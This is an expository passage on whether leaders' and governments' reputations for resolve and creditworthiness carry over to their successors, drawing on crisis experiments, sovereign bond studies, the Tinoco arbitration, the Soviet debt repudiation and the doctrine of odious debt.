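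Kathleen Powers of Dartmouth College, a reviewer in the forum, pointed out a problem with letting participants choose what to read. In the experiment on repeated encounters, nearly 87% looked up the leader's statements at the first stage, but only 60% looked up the leader's behaviour at the second and 45% at the third. The later results therefore describe people who cared enough about behaviour to click on it. Many others relied on their first impression, which Powers thinks may also happen in real life.

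Lupton also used translated Soviet documents to study how Khrushchev judged Eisenhower and Kennedy. Khrushchev based his early view of Eisenhower partly on Eisenhower's record as a general in the Second World War, and came to see him as resolute. Kennedy had campaigned on tough language, but in April 1961 he hesitated over the Bay of Pigs, a failed invasion of Cuba by US-trained exiles. He also made strong statements about defending Berlin and did not follow them with decisive action. Khrushchev concluded that Kennedy lacked resolve, and this reputation lasted until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy therefore did not simply inherit Eisenhower's reputation.

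The documents can be read in other ways. At a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower held back and Khrushchev thought him subordinate to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, so Khrushchev emphasised Dulles's resolve instead. Powers suggests that Khrushchev may have expected American toughness and looked for someone who showed it. His reaction also fits the influence theory, since he paid most attention to the man he thought was making the decisions. Powers adds that the case studies cannot show that an opponent's reputation made Khrushchev back down, because leaders may cite a rival's resolve afterwards to justify a choice they made for other reasons.

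Lupton's experiments also compared democracies with other governments, and the type of government did not affect how resolute participants thought a leader was. She calls the comparison blunt. It does not test the influence theory, which concerns how much of a reputation leaves with the leader. She suspects that in a personal dictatorship the leader's reputation quickly becomes the state's.

### Reputations earned at home

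Foreign governments may know a good deal about a leader who has never faced an international crisis. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, although the public sympathised with them and the shortage of controllers disrupted flights. His national security adviser called the dismissals Reagan's first foreign policy decision. An aide to the Democratic speaker of the House reported that they had impressed Soviet officials in Moscow.

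*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) sets out when a leader's choice at home should change their reputation abroad. One condition is that the choice carries costs similar to those of war. A ruler who orders troops to fire on protesters shows that he will accept deaths, which is relevant to whether he would fight a war. A leader who refuses to compromise on health care risks failure and public anger, which are less like the costs of war.

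The other condition is that the domestic choice matters much more to the leader than foreign policy does. A weak leader may fight over a minor international dispute to look tough in later ones, so observers learn less from seeing him fight. A ruler facing mass protests in his capital is trying to stay in power and is unlikely to be thinking about how future rivals will see him, so his response is better evidence of his real disposition.

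In one experiment, respondents read randomly varied descriptions of a leader's past choices and estimated how likely the leader was to stand firm in a future crisis. Violently suppressing protests raised the estimates about as much as having fought in an earlier international crisis. Staging a coup and bargaining hard over health care also raised them, and the three domestic choices together had a larger effect than fighting. In a supplementary experiment with a different design, domestic choices again mattered, but no single one had as much effect as fighting. The evidence that domestic choices affect expectations of how firmly a leader will act abroad is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can matter as much as fighting.

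A foreign government can use this kind of evidence before a new leader has made any decision abroad, so it need not begin by assuming that the leader will act like the average candidate. Jennifer Spindel of the University of New Hampshire, another reviewer of Lupton's book, asks whether Joe Biden's years as vice-president gave him a settled reputation before he became president. Goldfien and colleagues asked respondents only about the leader who had made the choices, so their study does not show how much of a reputation earned at home would pass to the next leader. Some of it might, since an army that has fired on a crowd remains in place when the ruler who gave the order leaves.

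### Whether governments judge by past actions at all

All of this assumes that governments use past behaviour to judge resolve, which some political scientists deny. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer drew on psychology to argue that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. People give someone a reputation only if they explain an act by character rather than circumstances, and he thought they explain a rival's unwelcome acts by character and its welcome ones by circumstances. A rival's retreat is welcome, so its opponents decide that it had no better option and do not expect it to retreat again.

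Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion from the records of Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American officials in the Cold War. He found that they judged a rival's threats by its military power and what it had at stake, not by whether it had backed down before. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had earlier found a great deal of evidence that statesmen worry about their own reputations, but little that they judge others by past conduct. If the sceptics are right, a new leader has no reputation for resolve to inherit, good or bad.

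Renshon and colleagues explain why historical research might miss reputations that do exist. Officials seldom write down what everyone involved already knows. Leaders also choose their disputes with reputation in mind, so those who would lose most by backing down tend to avoid disputes in which they would have to. The retreats that historians can study are therefore likely to be the less damaging ones.

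The third reason is that past behaviour can shape beliefs about what a rival wants. Suppose an official sees a neighbouring country give up its claim to an island and concludes that the country cares little about its remote islands. In a crisis years later, he may write only that the neighbour has little interest in the island at issue. A historian would count this as a judgment about interests, although it came from past behaviour.

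According to War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, a reply to the sceptics, reputation has clearer effects on whether a crisis starts than on who wins it. The article's example is Saddam Hussein, the president of Iraq, who concluded that the United States would not accept heavy losses in city fighting to remove him. He based this on its withdrawal from Lebanon after the killing of American marines there in 1983, its decision not to advance on Baghdad in 1991, its withdrawal from Somalia and its reluctance to risk casualties in the Kosovo war of 1999.

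Three different presidents had made those decisions, but Saddam treated them as the record of one country. As a result, he badly misjudged the United States in 2003, when American troops under a fourth president took Baghdad.

Another War on the Rocks article, by the sceptic who wrote *Cheap Threats*, draws a different lesson from Saddam's case. Saddam considered how the United States had behaved in past conflicts and believed that it would act against him in 2003, but he resisted anyway. Both accounts can be true if he expected an attack but thought the Americans would stop short of a costly battle for Baghdad. A reputation for carrying out threats may make a threat believable without making the other side give in.

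In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler reviewed newer books on the subject. They saw progress towards agreement that reputation matters, but thought scholars still knew too little about the psychology of the people who judge it. The survey experiments have this gap too. Respondents used the record even when they knew the balance of power, but they were not told how much Country A valued the territory. They may have inferred this from its past behaviour, which Press would call judging by interests and his critics would call reputation.

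How observers judge a successor depends on which of these explanations they believe. A foreign minister who believes a neighbour stood firm because its president was stubborn should reconsider when the president leaves. A minister who believes it stood firm because the disputed territory contains its only deep-water port should expect that the next president will probably want to keep the port too.

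## How lenders judge a new government

Governments borrow by selling bonds, which are promises to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. A thirty-year bond will probably outlast several governments, so its buyer has to guess how future leaders will treat the debt. Bond prices reflect these guesses, so researchers can track lenders' reactions to a change of government day by day, which they cannot do with a foreign minister's private opinion of a rival.

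### Why repayment depends on reputation

Foreign lenders can rarely seize the property of a government that defaults, and their own governments seldom use force to collect. *Punishing the Prince* (McGillivray and Smith, 2008) therefore treats the refusal of future loans as lenders' harshest threat. Even this threat can fail, because a government in default may find a new lender by promising to repay that lender first.

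Governments are glad of the money when they borrow, but to repay it they have to raise taxes, so they are always tempted to break the promise. Lenders charge for this risk. If they expect a default with probability γ, a default would cost them everything and a safe loan would earn nothing, they break even at an interest rate of

r = γ / (1 − γ)

A 5% risk of default therefore calls for a rate of 5.3%, and a 20% risk for a rate of 25%. Investors usually quote the extra cost as a *spread*, the difference in yield between a country's bonds and US government bonds of similar length.

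High interest rates can themselves make a default more likely. They make the debt harder to repay, and they make future loans less attractive, so the government has less reason to protect its access to them.

### What lenders learn in good times and bad

Tomz (2007) explains in *Reputation and International Cooperation* how lenders form their expectations. He sorts borrowers into three types. "Stalwarts" pay in good times and bad. "Fair-weather" borrowers pay when the economy is healthy and default when it is not. "Lemons" may default even in good times.

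Lenders learn most when a borrower does something that other types of borrower would not have done. They learn little from a payment during a boom, because stalwarts and fair-weather borrowers both pay then. A payment during a slump is much stronger evidence that the borrower is a stalwart.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose lenders think that 40% of new borrowers are stalwarts, 40% are fair-weather borrowers and 20% are lemons. One year in ten is bad. Fair-weather borrowers default in bad years, and lemons default in bad years and in a fifth of good ones. Bayes' rule and the break-even formula give the following results.

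| Borrower's record | Stalwart | Fair-weather | Lemon | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (new borrower) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 10.6% |
| Paid in five good years | 46% | 46% | 8% | 7.2% |
| Paid in one bad year | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Defaulted in one bad year | 0% | 67% | 33% | 19.0% |
| Defaulted in one good year | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38.9% |

New borrowers pay higher interest than borrowers who have repaid for years because lenders cannot yet tell whether they are likely to repay. A default hurts a borrower's reputation more in a good year than in a bad one, when even a borrower with decent intentions might have defaulted.

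Tomz tested the theory on three centuries of lending, using archives in nine countries. He compared new borrowers with seasoned ones, studied expert opinion about borrowers, and looked at reputations in good times and bad. He found strong support for the theory. Jervis, who in 1982 had found little solid evidence about reputations, endorsed Tomz's book, writing that it clearly establishes that a state's past behaviour affects the interest rate it pays.

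Tomz also found surprisingly little evidence that creditors had forced governments to repay by threatening military action, imposing trade sanctions or agreeing among themselves to withhold new loans. There was at least one collective rule of this kind, though. In 1827, after Spain tried to list a new bond while in default on old ones, the London Stock Exchange's committee refused to recognise trades in new bonds of any foreign government that had not paid the dividends on its earlier loans.

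### Whether the record belongs to the country

*Elections, Ideology and Experience*, by Brooks, Cunha and Mosley, cites Tomz, together with McGillivray and Smith, for the idea that a new governing party may lead investors to reassess a government's reputation. Tomz's own wording is easy to read as saying that a debt reputation belongs to the country, because he writes of countries moving up and down a "reputational ladder" when they act contrary to investors' expectations.

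The two readings are compatible. Lenders keep the record under the country's name, but they use it to judge how willing the people in charge are to repay, and an election can change those people. On this reading, Tomz claims only that lenders start from the country's record and that a new government gives them a reason to reconsider how informative it is. They do not have to discard it.

With the invented figures and a persistence (λ) of 0.5, a change of government would raise the break-even rate from 0 to 5.0% for a country that paid in a bad year, because the new leaders might not be stalwarts. For a country that defaulted in a good year, it would lower the rate from 38.9% to 23.2%, still more than twice a new borrower's rate.

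Lenders cannot infer λ from Tomz's types alone. It could be close to 1 in a country where every party depends on bondholders' goodwill, and much lower where only one of the two parties lends to the government.

England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 was such a case, according to David Stasavage's research, which McGillivray and Smith describe. Parliament had just deposed King James II, and new borrowing now needed its consent. The Whigs came from the merchant classes, and their supporters held much of the government's debt. The Tories came from the landed gentry, few of whom lent to the government. Lenders offered Whig and Tory governments noticeably different terms, although both borrowed on behalf of the same country.

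### Where the leader is hard to remove

McGillivray and Smith assume that lenders hold a default against the leader who ordered it and are willing to lend again to a successor. Citizens who can easily remove a leader will therefore dismiss one who defaults, so that the country can borrow again. This gives leaders who are easy to remove a strong reason to pay, whatever they think about debt. But a leader who is hard to remove can default and stay in power, so the risk of default depends on the state of the economy and on how much that leader minds defaulting.

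In the paper's numerical example, a secure ruler who cares strongly about repaying can borrow at 0.17%, while a secure ruler who does not care pays 9.2%. If citizens can easily remove the ruler, the rate is close to zero for both types of ruler.

A change of leader should therefore affect bond prices in dictatorships but barely move them in established democracies. To test this, McGillivray and Smith classified countries by the size of the *winning coalition*, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Their scale runs from 0, for a small clique, to 1, for a broad electorate. They followed monthly indices of government bond values up to 2004.

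In a month when the leader changed, the bond index fell by about 5% in countries with the smallest coalitions and hardly moved in those with the largest. Unexplained monthly movements in the smallest-coalition countries were typically about 13% in ordinary months and 29% in months with a new leader. In the largest-coalition countries, they were typically 3% to 4% in both.

McGillivray and Smith suggest that prices fell because investors dislike uncertainty and know little about a dictator's successor. The drop does not show that investors expected the successor to be worse than his predecessor.

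The evidence for the 5% fall is fragile. The effect disappeared when McGillivray and Smith controlled for economic growth, inflation, exchange rates, exports and the size of the debt. Missing economic data had removed most small-coalition countries from this analysis, leaving only seven changes of leader among them. The effect returned, at about 4.6%, when McGillivray and Smith dropped debt and exports and let the influence of economic conditions differ between countries, but it was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

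Between 1824 and 2003, countries with the largest coalitions were in default on their bonds in 4% of years, compared with 7% to 12% for the others. The rate was highest in the middle of the scale, so default did not decline steadily as leaders became easier to remove. The data also omit some of the worst risks, because lenders lend little to governments that seem certain to default.

If a leader had defaulted, however, replacing that leader improved the country's credit. This is the strongest reason to think that lenders partly blame the person. The finding also fits an episode in the 1840s, when several US states, including Pennsylvania and Maryland, defaulted. George Peabody, a banker who had organised the sale of many of their bonds, helped coordinate campaigns against politicians who supported default. Voters removed many of them, and many of the states regained their credit.

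Argentina's default on more than $100 billion in late 2001 is harder to interpret. The country changed leaders four times between 21 December and 2 January. Eduardo Duhalde, who became president, kept the country in default, and bond values did not begin to recover until later. McGillivray and Smith see the case as support for their theory, because the leaders responsible lost their jobs. But the peso also collapsed after years worth exactly one US dollar. This made Argentina's dollar debts far more expensive to repay, and new leaders could do little about that in their first weeks.

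### Elections and left-wing governments

Investors often worry that a left-wing government will spend more, let inflation rise or refuse to repay its debts. If they regularly acted on this fear, a left-wing victory would raise a country's borrowing costs. *Sovereign Risk and Government Change* (Brooks, Cunha and Mosley, 2022) examined 74 developing countries between 1994 and 2015 and found no systematic effect on borrowing costs from elections in general or from left-wing victories.

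In the earlier working paper, Brooks and colleagues studied 117 national elections in 47 developing countries. They measured how each country's spread moved in the 90 days before the vote, after allowing for global conditions and other predictable influences. They compared these movements with those in 5,000 randomly chosen 90-day periods that were not near an election, and called a movement abnormal if it fell outside the range that covered 90% of those periods.

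| Type of election | Elections with an abnormal movement |
|---|---|
| All | 32 of 117 (27%) |
| New chief executive | 26 of 75 (35%) |
| Chief executive kept office | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| Left-wing winner | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Right-wing or centrist winner | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Switch from right to left | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Switch from left to right | 3 of 7 (43%) |

About 10% of elections would count as abnormal by chance, and the figure for leaders who kept office is close to that. Investors seem to react when a new leader is coming, but no more to left-wing leaders than to right-wing ones. The groups with a change of party are very small, and the working paper's text gives slightly different percentages from its tables. The count includes movements in either direction, and it stops on election day, so it shows what investors expected of a new government, not how they judged it in office.

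Brooks and colleagues found that spreads did become more volatile when a left-wing government took office, and that the volatility fell as the government stayed in power. They attribute this to the variety of left-wing parties. Some had nationalised industries, while others had welcomed foreign investors and paid their debts on time. Lenders therefore learned little from the label "left-wing" and disagreed about what it meant in each case.

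Suppose half the investors think a new government has a 2% chance of defaulting and the other half think it has a 10% chance. The average estimate is 6%, which may be no higher than it was under the old government. But each piece of news, such as the choice of a finance minister, leads some investors to switch estimates, and bond prices move as a result. After a few budgets, most investors agree because they have seen what the government does.

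McGillivray and Smith found that a new leader lowers bond prices, but only where leaders are hard to remove. The 117 elections all took place in countries with fairly democratic institutions, where both teams found little effect on the average cost of borrowing. The two teams differ on volatility, which did not rise after changes of leader in McGillivray and Smith's largest-coalition countries. One possible reason is that their data included rich democracies, where lenders have seen many parties hold office and all of them repay their debts.

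### Mexico in 2018 and Brazil in 2002

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing candidate, led the polls throughout Mexico's 2018 presidential campaign and won with 53% of the vote, against 22% for his nearest rival. Investors had little doubt that he would win, so they were not reacting to a close race. His party, MORENA, dated only from 2014 and had never governed the country. Some observers compared him with Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's late socialist president, while others expected him to become more moderate once elected. In the last weeks of the campaign, he began to speak more warmly of private business.

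Brooks and colleagues show that Mexico's spread generally rose between late January and the vote on 1 July, and that it moved more from day to day than in late 2017. The spread stayed at roughly two to three percentage points, so investors were nervous but did not expect a default. Some of the rise probably had other causes, such as campaign violence, which killed more than 130 political figures, and a trade dispute with the United States.

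Investors reacted far more sharply to Brazil's 2002 election. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the candidate of the left-wing Workers' Party, had lost three earlier presidential elections, and his party had a history of hostility to foreign creditors. Brazil's debt managers feared what they called the "Lula effect", and from late 2001 they arranged the debt so that less of it would need refinancing around the election. By the autumn of 2002 the spread on Brazil's dollar bonds had passed 20 percentage points, about three times its level in the spring.

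Lula had promised in June to respect existing contracts, but this did not reassure investors. He took office in January 2003 and tightened the budget, and by the end of that year the spread had fallen to about five points. Argentina's default and a worldwide retreat from risky investments had also pushed the spread up in 2002, so the fall was not all due to Lula.

Lenders at first relied on what they knew of Lula's party and then judged him by his own conduct, as participants in Lupton's experiments did with new leaders. In the meantime, borrowing was expensive for Brazil. At a spread of 20 percentage points, each $100 million borrowed for a year costs $20 million more than it would cost the US government.

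### What lasts longer than a government

An election may unsettle lenders for about a year, but a default affects a country's borrowing for much longer. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, studied 54,881 loans and bonds that private foreign lenders provided to 120 developing countries between 1970 and 2020. They could identify the lender in each loan, which earlier researchers mostly could not.

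Graf von Luckner and Horn found that 61% of defaulting governments got new money from at least one private lender within a year, and that the median wait was nine months. Economists had long assumed that lenders shut defaulters out entirely for several years. Earlier studies had looked at a country's total debt to private lenders, which can fall even while some lenders are making new loans. After Ecuador defaulted in 1999, for example, its total shrank for years because the government was repaying old loans, although several banks had lent it more. Measured by total debt, the median wait was 36 months.

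Defaulters lost about half their creditors, or around 30 lenders on average, within five years. More than half of defaulters issued no international bond for ten years. Defaulters also relied more on lenders that specialise in risky countries.

After a default, new lending fell by 53% on average, and by 80% to 90% around the fourth year. Ten years after the default, a country's total new borrowing was still about 75% below its earlier level. Interest rates rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the third to fifth years, so governments apparently borrowed much less rather than paying much higher rates. These rates cover only loans that lenders made, so they exclude any offers that were too expensive for a government to accept.

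Graf von Luckner and Horn's data do not record changes of government, so they do not directly show how much of the damage passes from one government to the next. But few governments last ten years. Brazil defaulted in 1982 under a military government, and the average quality of its lenders fell sharply. Graf von Luckner and Horn ranked lenders by the credit ratings of the other countries they lent to. Brazil did not regain its earlier position until the early 2000s, after a return to democracy and four more presidents.

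This seems to conflict with McGillivray and Smith's finding that replacing a defaulting leader improves a country's credit, but the two studies measure different things. A bond index measures what investors will pay for existing bonds, and it can rise on the day a new finance minister makes a convincing speech. Before lending again, a bank that has closed its desk for a country has to hire people who know the country and accept that its last loan went unpaid. A new leader may raise bond prices quickly and still have few lenders to borrow from.

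### How a defaulter recovers

The long recovery makes sense if lenders cannot tell whether a country's willingness to pay has changed. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) models a government whose hidden type switches back and forth between committed, which cannot default, and opportunistic, which can. Lecture slides on the model, also titled *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, describe each switch as the arrival, at a random time, of the "next government on list", which is of the other type.

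An opportunistic government borrows exactly as a committed one would, so lenders learn nothing from how much it borrows. It reveals itself only by defaulting, which it does at a random time. Lenders then know they are dealing with an opportunist, but they also know that a committed government may replace it at any moment. Each year without a default makes them more confident that a committed government has taken over.

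The recovery can be followed with invented numbers. Suppose an opportunistic government has a 20% chance of defaulting in any year and a 5% chance of giving way to a committed one. A committed government has a 2% chance of giving way to an opportunist. If *p* is the lenders' belief that the government is committed, a year without default changes it in two steps:

after no default: p′ = p / [p + 0.8 × (1 − p)]

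after possible replacement: next year's p = 0.98 × p′ + 0.05 × (1 − p′)

| Years since the default | Belief that the government is committed | Expected chance of default in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 31% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 20 | 89% | 2% |

Persistence in this example is 0.93 a year, which is 1 minus the sum of the two chances of replacement. Over ten years it falls to 0.48, so lenders can still learn something about the present government from the old one's type.

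In the full model, the opportunistic government chooses its chance of defaulting instead of having a constant 20% chance. As a result, recovery ends at a definite time, which Amador and Phelan call the "graduation date". Until then, bond prices and total debt rise with the time since the last default. After the graduation date, the country's reputation is at its highest level and bond prices stay constant. Their companion paper, *Reputation and Partial Default* (2021), allows for governments that repay part of what they owe.

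The growth of borrowing with time since default matches what Graf von Luckner and Horn found. The effect on prices is harder to confirm because interest rates in their data rose so little. They propose a version of the model in which each lender has its own minimum for a country's reputation. After a default, the strictest lenders leave, and the country has to rebuild its reputation by borrowing from the more tolerant ones and repaying them.

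In this version of the model, lenders cannot all stop lending to a country for good. If they did, the country could not default, so its reputation would be perfect and lenders would want to lend to it again. The model also explains why some countries default repeatedly. A government that has just lost half its lenders has less to lose by defaulting on the rest.

Both models leave out the fact that lenders can see an election. If lenders could see governments being replaced in Amador and Phelan's model, they would know at once that the type had switched, and a defaulter's reputation would recover the day its government fell. In practice, voters may replace one opportunist with another, so lenders who see a new president still have to wait to learn which type they are dealing with.

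### Damaged reputation or weak economy

A country that defaults is usually in economic trouble, and lenders might avoid it for that reason alone. Simply comparing defaulters with other countries doesn't show whether lenders are reacting to the trouble or to the default itself. In Graf von Luckner and Horn's data, countries that have defaulted appear to borrow more than others, because a country has to borrow heavily before it can default on much.

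Graf von Luckner and Horn therefore calculated the 53% fall by comparing what each lender provided to a defaulting country with what it provided to its other clients in the same year, allowing for how much it usually lent to each. This rules out a shortage of money among the lenders as the cause, but Graf von Luckner and Horn acknowledge that it does not rule out a recession in the borrowing country at the time of the default.

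Two of their other results suggest that reputation matters. First, lending was steady in the years before a default and fell only when the default happened. A slowly weakening economy would probably have deterred lenders earlier, though a sudden crisis could have caused both the default and the fall in lending. Second, lenders who kept dealing with the country returned to roughly their old level of lending within several years, while new lenders stayed away for much longer. A weak economy should deter both groups, but those who stayed may have done so because they knew the country better or hoped to recover old loans.

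Tomz's distinction between good times and bad offers a more direct test. If lenders cared only about a country's ability to pay, it would not matter, once the economy had recovered, whether the country had defaulted in a boom or a slump. If they care about willingness to pay, two countries with identical economies today should pay different rates when one of them defaulted without needing to.

A change of leader is another test, because the economy is much the same the week after a president leaves as it was the week before. McGillivray and Smith found that bond prices recover after a defaulting leader goes, which is evidence that some of the damage came from lenders' opinion of that leader. It is not conclusive, because investors may also expect the new leader to manage the economy better, making the country more able to repay and not just more willing.

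## Which debts and treaties bind the next government

Under international law, debts and treaties belong to the state, so a new government inherits them whatever lenders and allies think of its character. No world authority can force it to pay or comply. But if it refuses, it breaks its own state's promise, and it cannot excuse itself by saying that an earlier government made that promise.

Lawyers distinguish a change of government, which replaces the people in charge and sometimes the constitution, from a change of state, which alters the state itself. When an empire breaks up, for example, its debts then have to be divided. Oosterlinck (2004) recounts in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* that after the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, the Treaty of Berlin assigned part of the Ottoman debt to Bulgaria, Montenegro and Serbia. Legal experts suggested dividing it by land, population or tax revenue,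 but the governments did not settle the shares until the Treaty of Lausanne in the 1920s.

### The Tinoco arbitration

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army to overthrow the president. He held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and replaced the constitution of 1871 with his own. By 1919 he had lost his popularity. He left for Europe in August, and his government fell in September. The restored congress passed the Law of Nullities in August 1920, over the new president's veto. The law cancelled every contract that Tinoco's executive had made with private parties, along with banknotes from his last months in power.

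Britain objected on behalf of two companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998 of the cancelled notes, each for 1,000 colones. The Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company held the right to look for oil in half the country and to exploit what it found for fifty years. The two governments asked William Howard Taft, the US chief justice and a former president, to decide. His award of October 1923 appears in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923). Taft took the general rule from the American jurist John Bassett Moore: "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired".

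Costa Rica replied that Tinoco had never headed a real government, because he had seized power unconstitutionally and Britain itself had refused to recognise him. Taft thought it absurd to expect a revolution to obey the constitution it overthrows. He asked whether Tinoco had controlled the country, and found that he had done so for two years without a rival. Twenty states had recognised him. The United States and its wartime allies had refused because they disapproved of how he took power, so their refusal was weak evidence about whether he controlled the country.

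Tinoco's contracts could therefore bind his successors, and the Law of Nullities could not cancel a valid one. But the companies lost almost everything, because Taft also required each claim to have been valid against Tinoco's own government.

The bank's claim failed because it knew what the money was for. In July 1919, when Tinoco was plainly about to leave, it accepted the notes as a deposit and credited the government with money that soon paid for two drafts of $100,000. One covered Tinoco's "expenses of representation" on his coming trip abroad. The other gave his brother, José Joaquín, four years' salary and office costs in advance as minister to Italy. Taft held that the bank had to show it had supplied money for legitimate government use, and it could not.

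Taft still awarded the bank a $100,000 mortgage. After the brother died in the unrest of August 1919, the restored government had sued his estate and obtained the mortgage from his widow. Taft reasoned that Costa Rica could not disown the payment and also keep what it had recovered.

The oil company lost because its concession was invalid under Tinoco's own 1917 constitution. The concession protected the company from most future taxes, and only the two chambers of congress sitting together could grant that protection. The lower chamber had approved it alone. Tinoco had once vetoed a tax exemption for an insurance company on the same ground.

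A successor thus inherits its predecessor's legal defences along with its debts, so lenders have reason to check whether the officials signing have the power to do so under the rules in force that day, and where the money is going.

### The Soviet repudiation

Unlike Costa Rica, which disowned the contracts of a regime that had lasted less than three years, the Bolsheviks disowned the debts of an empire, and they had given notice long before. In a 1905 manifesto, quoted in International Viewpoint's *Origin and consequences of the debt repudiation of February 10 1918*, a council of workers' delegates warned that a victorious nation would not recognise the debts of the ruling Romanov family. The council argued that the autocracy had never had the people's confidence or received any authority from them, which in agency terms means that the tsar had borrowed in the name of a principal who had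 never appointed him.

The Provisional Government that replaced the tsar in 1917 took the ordinary view that it owed its predecessor's debts and pledged to repay them, according to Against the Current (2018), a socialist magazine. The Bolsheviks overthrew it that autumn, and on 8 February 1918 they repudiated all the bonds the tsarist government had issued.

French families had the most to lose. Since the 1890s, French governments had encouraged them to buy Russian bonds to strengthen the alliance with Russia. Russian securities made up about 4.5% of French private wealth, and 1.6 million investors filed claims in 1919. Oosterlinck followed the Paris price of a fifty-year bond issued in 1906 that paid 5% a year.

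| Date | Price as a share of face value |
|---|---|
| The day after the repudiation | 55% |
| Lowest point, 1918–19 | 45% |
| 21 October 1919 | 62.5% |
| Average, 1918–19 | 56.1% |

These prices were surprisingly high for bonds that the debtor had repudiated. By comparison, German bonds in London averaged less than 20% of face value during the Second World War. Oosterlinck argues that investors could still imagine three other payers. If the Bolsheviks lost the civil war, a new Russian government would probably honour the debt, and in October 1919 the anti-Bolshevik general Anton Denikin had advanced as far as Orel, south of Moscow. Poland and the Baltic states, as successors to parts of the empire, might also owe a share.

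The third possible payer was France. The French government had reimbursed its citizens for about half of what they had invested in the debts of the Mexican emperor Maximilian, which Benito Juárez's government refused to recognise after overthrowing him in the 1860s. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane (2006) linked movements in the Russian bond's price to hopes of a bailout, negotiations with the Soviets and the civil war, and concluded that the price mainly reflected investors' expectations of extreme events that never happened.

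The prices call for some caution, because trading almost stopped for months at a time. *Le Rentier*, a French investors' paper, wrote in August 1919 that the quotations mostly reflected speculators willing to take a large risk. Even so, holders who expected the repudiation to stand would have sold for far less. The prices suggest that holders were betting the government would change again and the next one would accept the continuity rule.

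The Bolsheviks stayed in power, and borrowing became hard for them. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Russian Credit* (1924) carried a report by two British politicians who toured the Baltic countries that year that no firm in any country bordering Russia would give it a day's credit. Some foreign banks still lent to them. International Viewpoint's *Reasserting debt repudiation ends with success*, which favours repudiation, reports a credit agreement with German banks in 1926 and a £10 million loan from London's Midland Bank in 1927. Carley and Debo's *Always in Need of Credit* records that even after that, a German diplomat, Schubert, complained to the French minister Aristide Briand that the Russians were "always in need of credit".

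The repudiation was only one reason lenders were reluctant. The Bolsheviks had also confiscated foreign businesses. According to the University of Warwick's *The Soviet economy and Anglo-Soviet trade*, British negotiators in the 1920s raised the confiscations and hostile Soviet propaganda as well as the unpaid debts. The Soviets counterclaimed for the damage British troops had done in the civil war.

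The better evidence that the repudiation itself hurt the Bolsheviks comes from how they justified it. According to Gill's *Rethinking sovereign default*, the legal scholar Odette Lienau found in a 2014 book on sovereign debt that some foreign creditors were willing to restructure the debt or invest again. The Bolsheviks could plausibly have pleaded poverty after years of war, but they insisted that the tsar's debts were illegitimate, which made a settlement much harder. Lienau takes what they gave up as a sign that they sincerely believed this.

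### Odious debt

Taft's ruling on the Royal Bank anticipated the doctrine of *odious debt*, which the Russian-born jurist Alexander Sack set out in 1927. On the usual reading, a successor need not repay a loan if the people neither consented to it nor benefited from it, and the lender knew this. The doctrine has never become settled law, and governments with a good case for using it often avoid it. After the fall of Saddam Hussein, Iraqi politicians, campaigners and senior American officials urged the new government to repudiate his debts. It instead negotiated a reduction based on what Iraq could afford, and Gill cites research finding that this won as much relief as refusing to pay would have, at much lower cost.

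In *Odious Debt* (2006), the economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer proposed that an independent body could declare a regime odious, and that loans made to the regime after that day would not bind its successors. Courts in the main financial centres would refuse to help lenders collect. A successor could then default on those loans without harming its reputation, because everyone would have known from the start that it did not have to repay them.

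Such a ban is attractive because it would largely enforce itself. Firms can profit by breaking trade sanctions, but a bank that breaks a loan ban risks losing its money. Suppose a dictator has an even chance of falling before a loan is due and a 5% chance of defaulting if he survives. If his successor is sure to refuse payment, the total risk of default is 52.5%, and lenders would have to charge 111% interest to break even.

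The main objection to the doctrine is that it would also frighten lenders away from decent governments. A tribunal reviewing old loans would often see a poor new democracy on one side and a rich bank on the other, and would be tempted to side with the debtor. The fear of cancellation would raise rates for every borrower, not only the few odious ones. If lenders to an ordinary government with a 5% default risk feared a further 2% chance that a tribunal would cancel the loan, their break-even rate would rise from 5.3% to 7.4%.

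Jayachandran and Kremer answer this objection by exempting existing loans. A lender checks a list, and a government that is not on it borrows as before. Their scheme therefore does not help countries still repaying the debts of a dictator who has already gone. The scheme also depends on who controls the list, since powerful states would be reluctant to see their allies on it.

The US government had tried a weaker version of this against Tinoco in February 1917, when it warned its citizens that it would not support any claims arising from business with his regime. Taft noted that Britain gave its citizens no such warning, but he treated the difference as a matter between each government and its own citizens.

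### Whether lenders have always insisted on continuity

Lienau doubts that lenders have always punished countries for disowning an old regime's debts. If they always did, the continuity rule would need no courts to enforce it. She argues that lenders can see why a government refuses to pay, and that some refusals reveal little about how it will treat its own debts. A democracy that rejects a dictator's loans, for example, may be a reliable borrower. Lenders have also competed with one another, so one might deal with a government that another was boycotting.

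On her account, the rule that every new government must pay its predecessor's debts became firmer after the Second World War, and especially after the 1970s. Nicaragua, Iran and the Philippines replaced their rulers in the 1970s and 1980s, and none repudiated its debts on principle. Gill lists Mexico in 1914, Czechoslovakia in 1952, Cuba in 1960 and Ghana in 1979 among the governments that repudiated debts after a change of regime.

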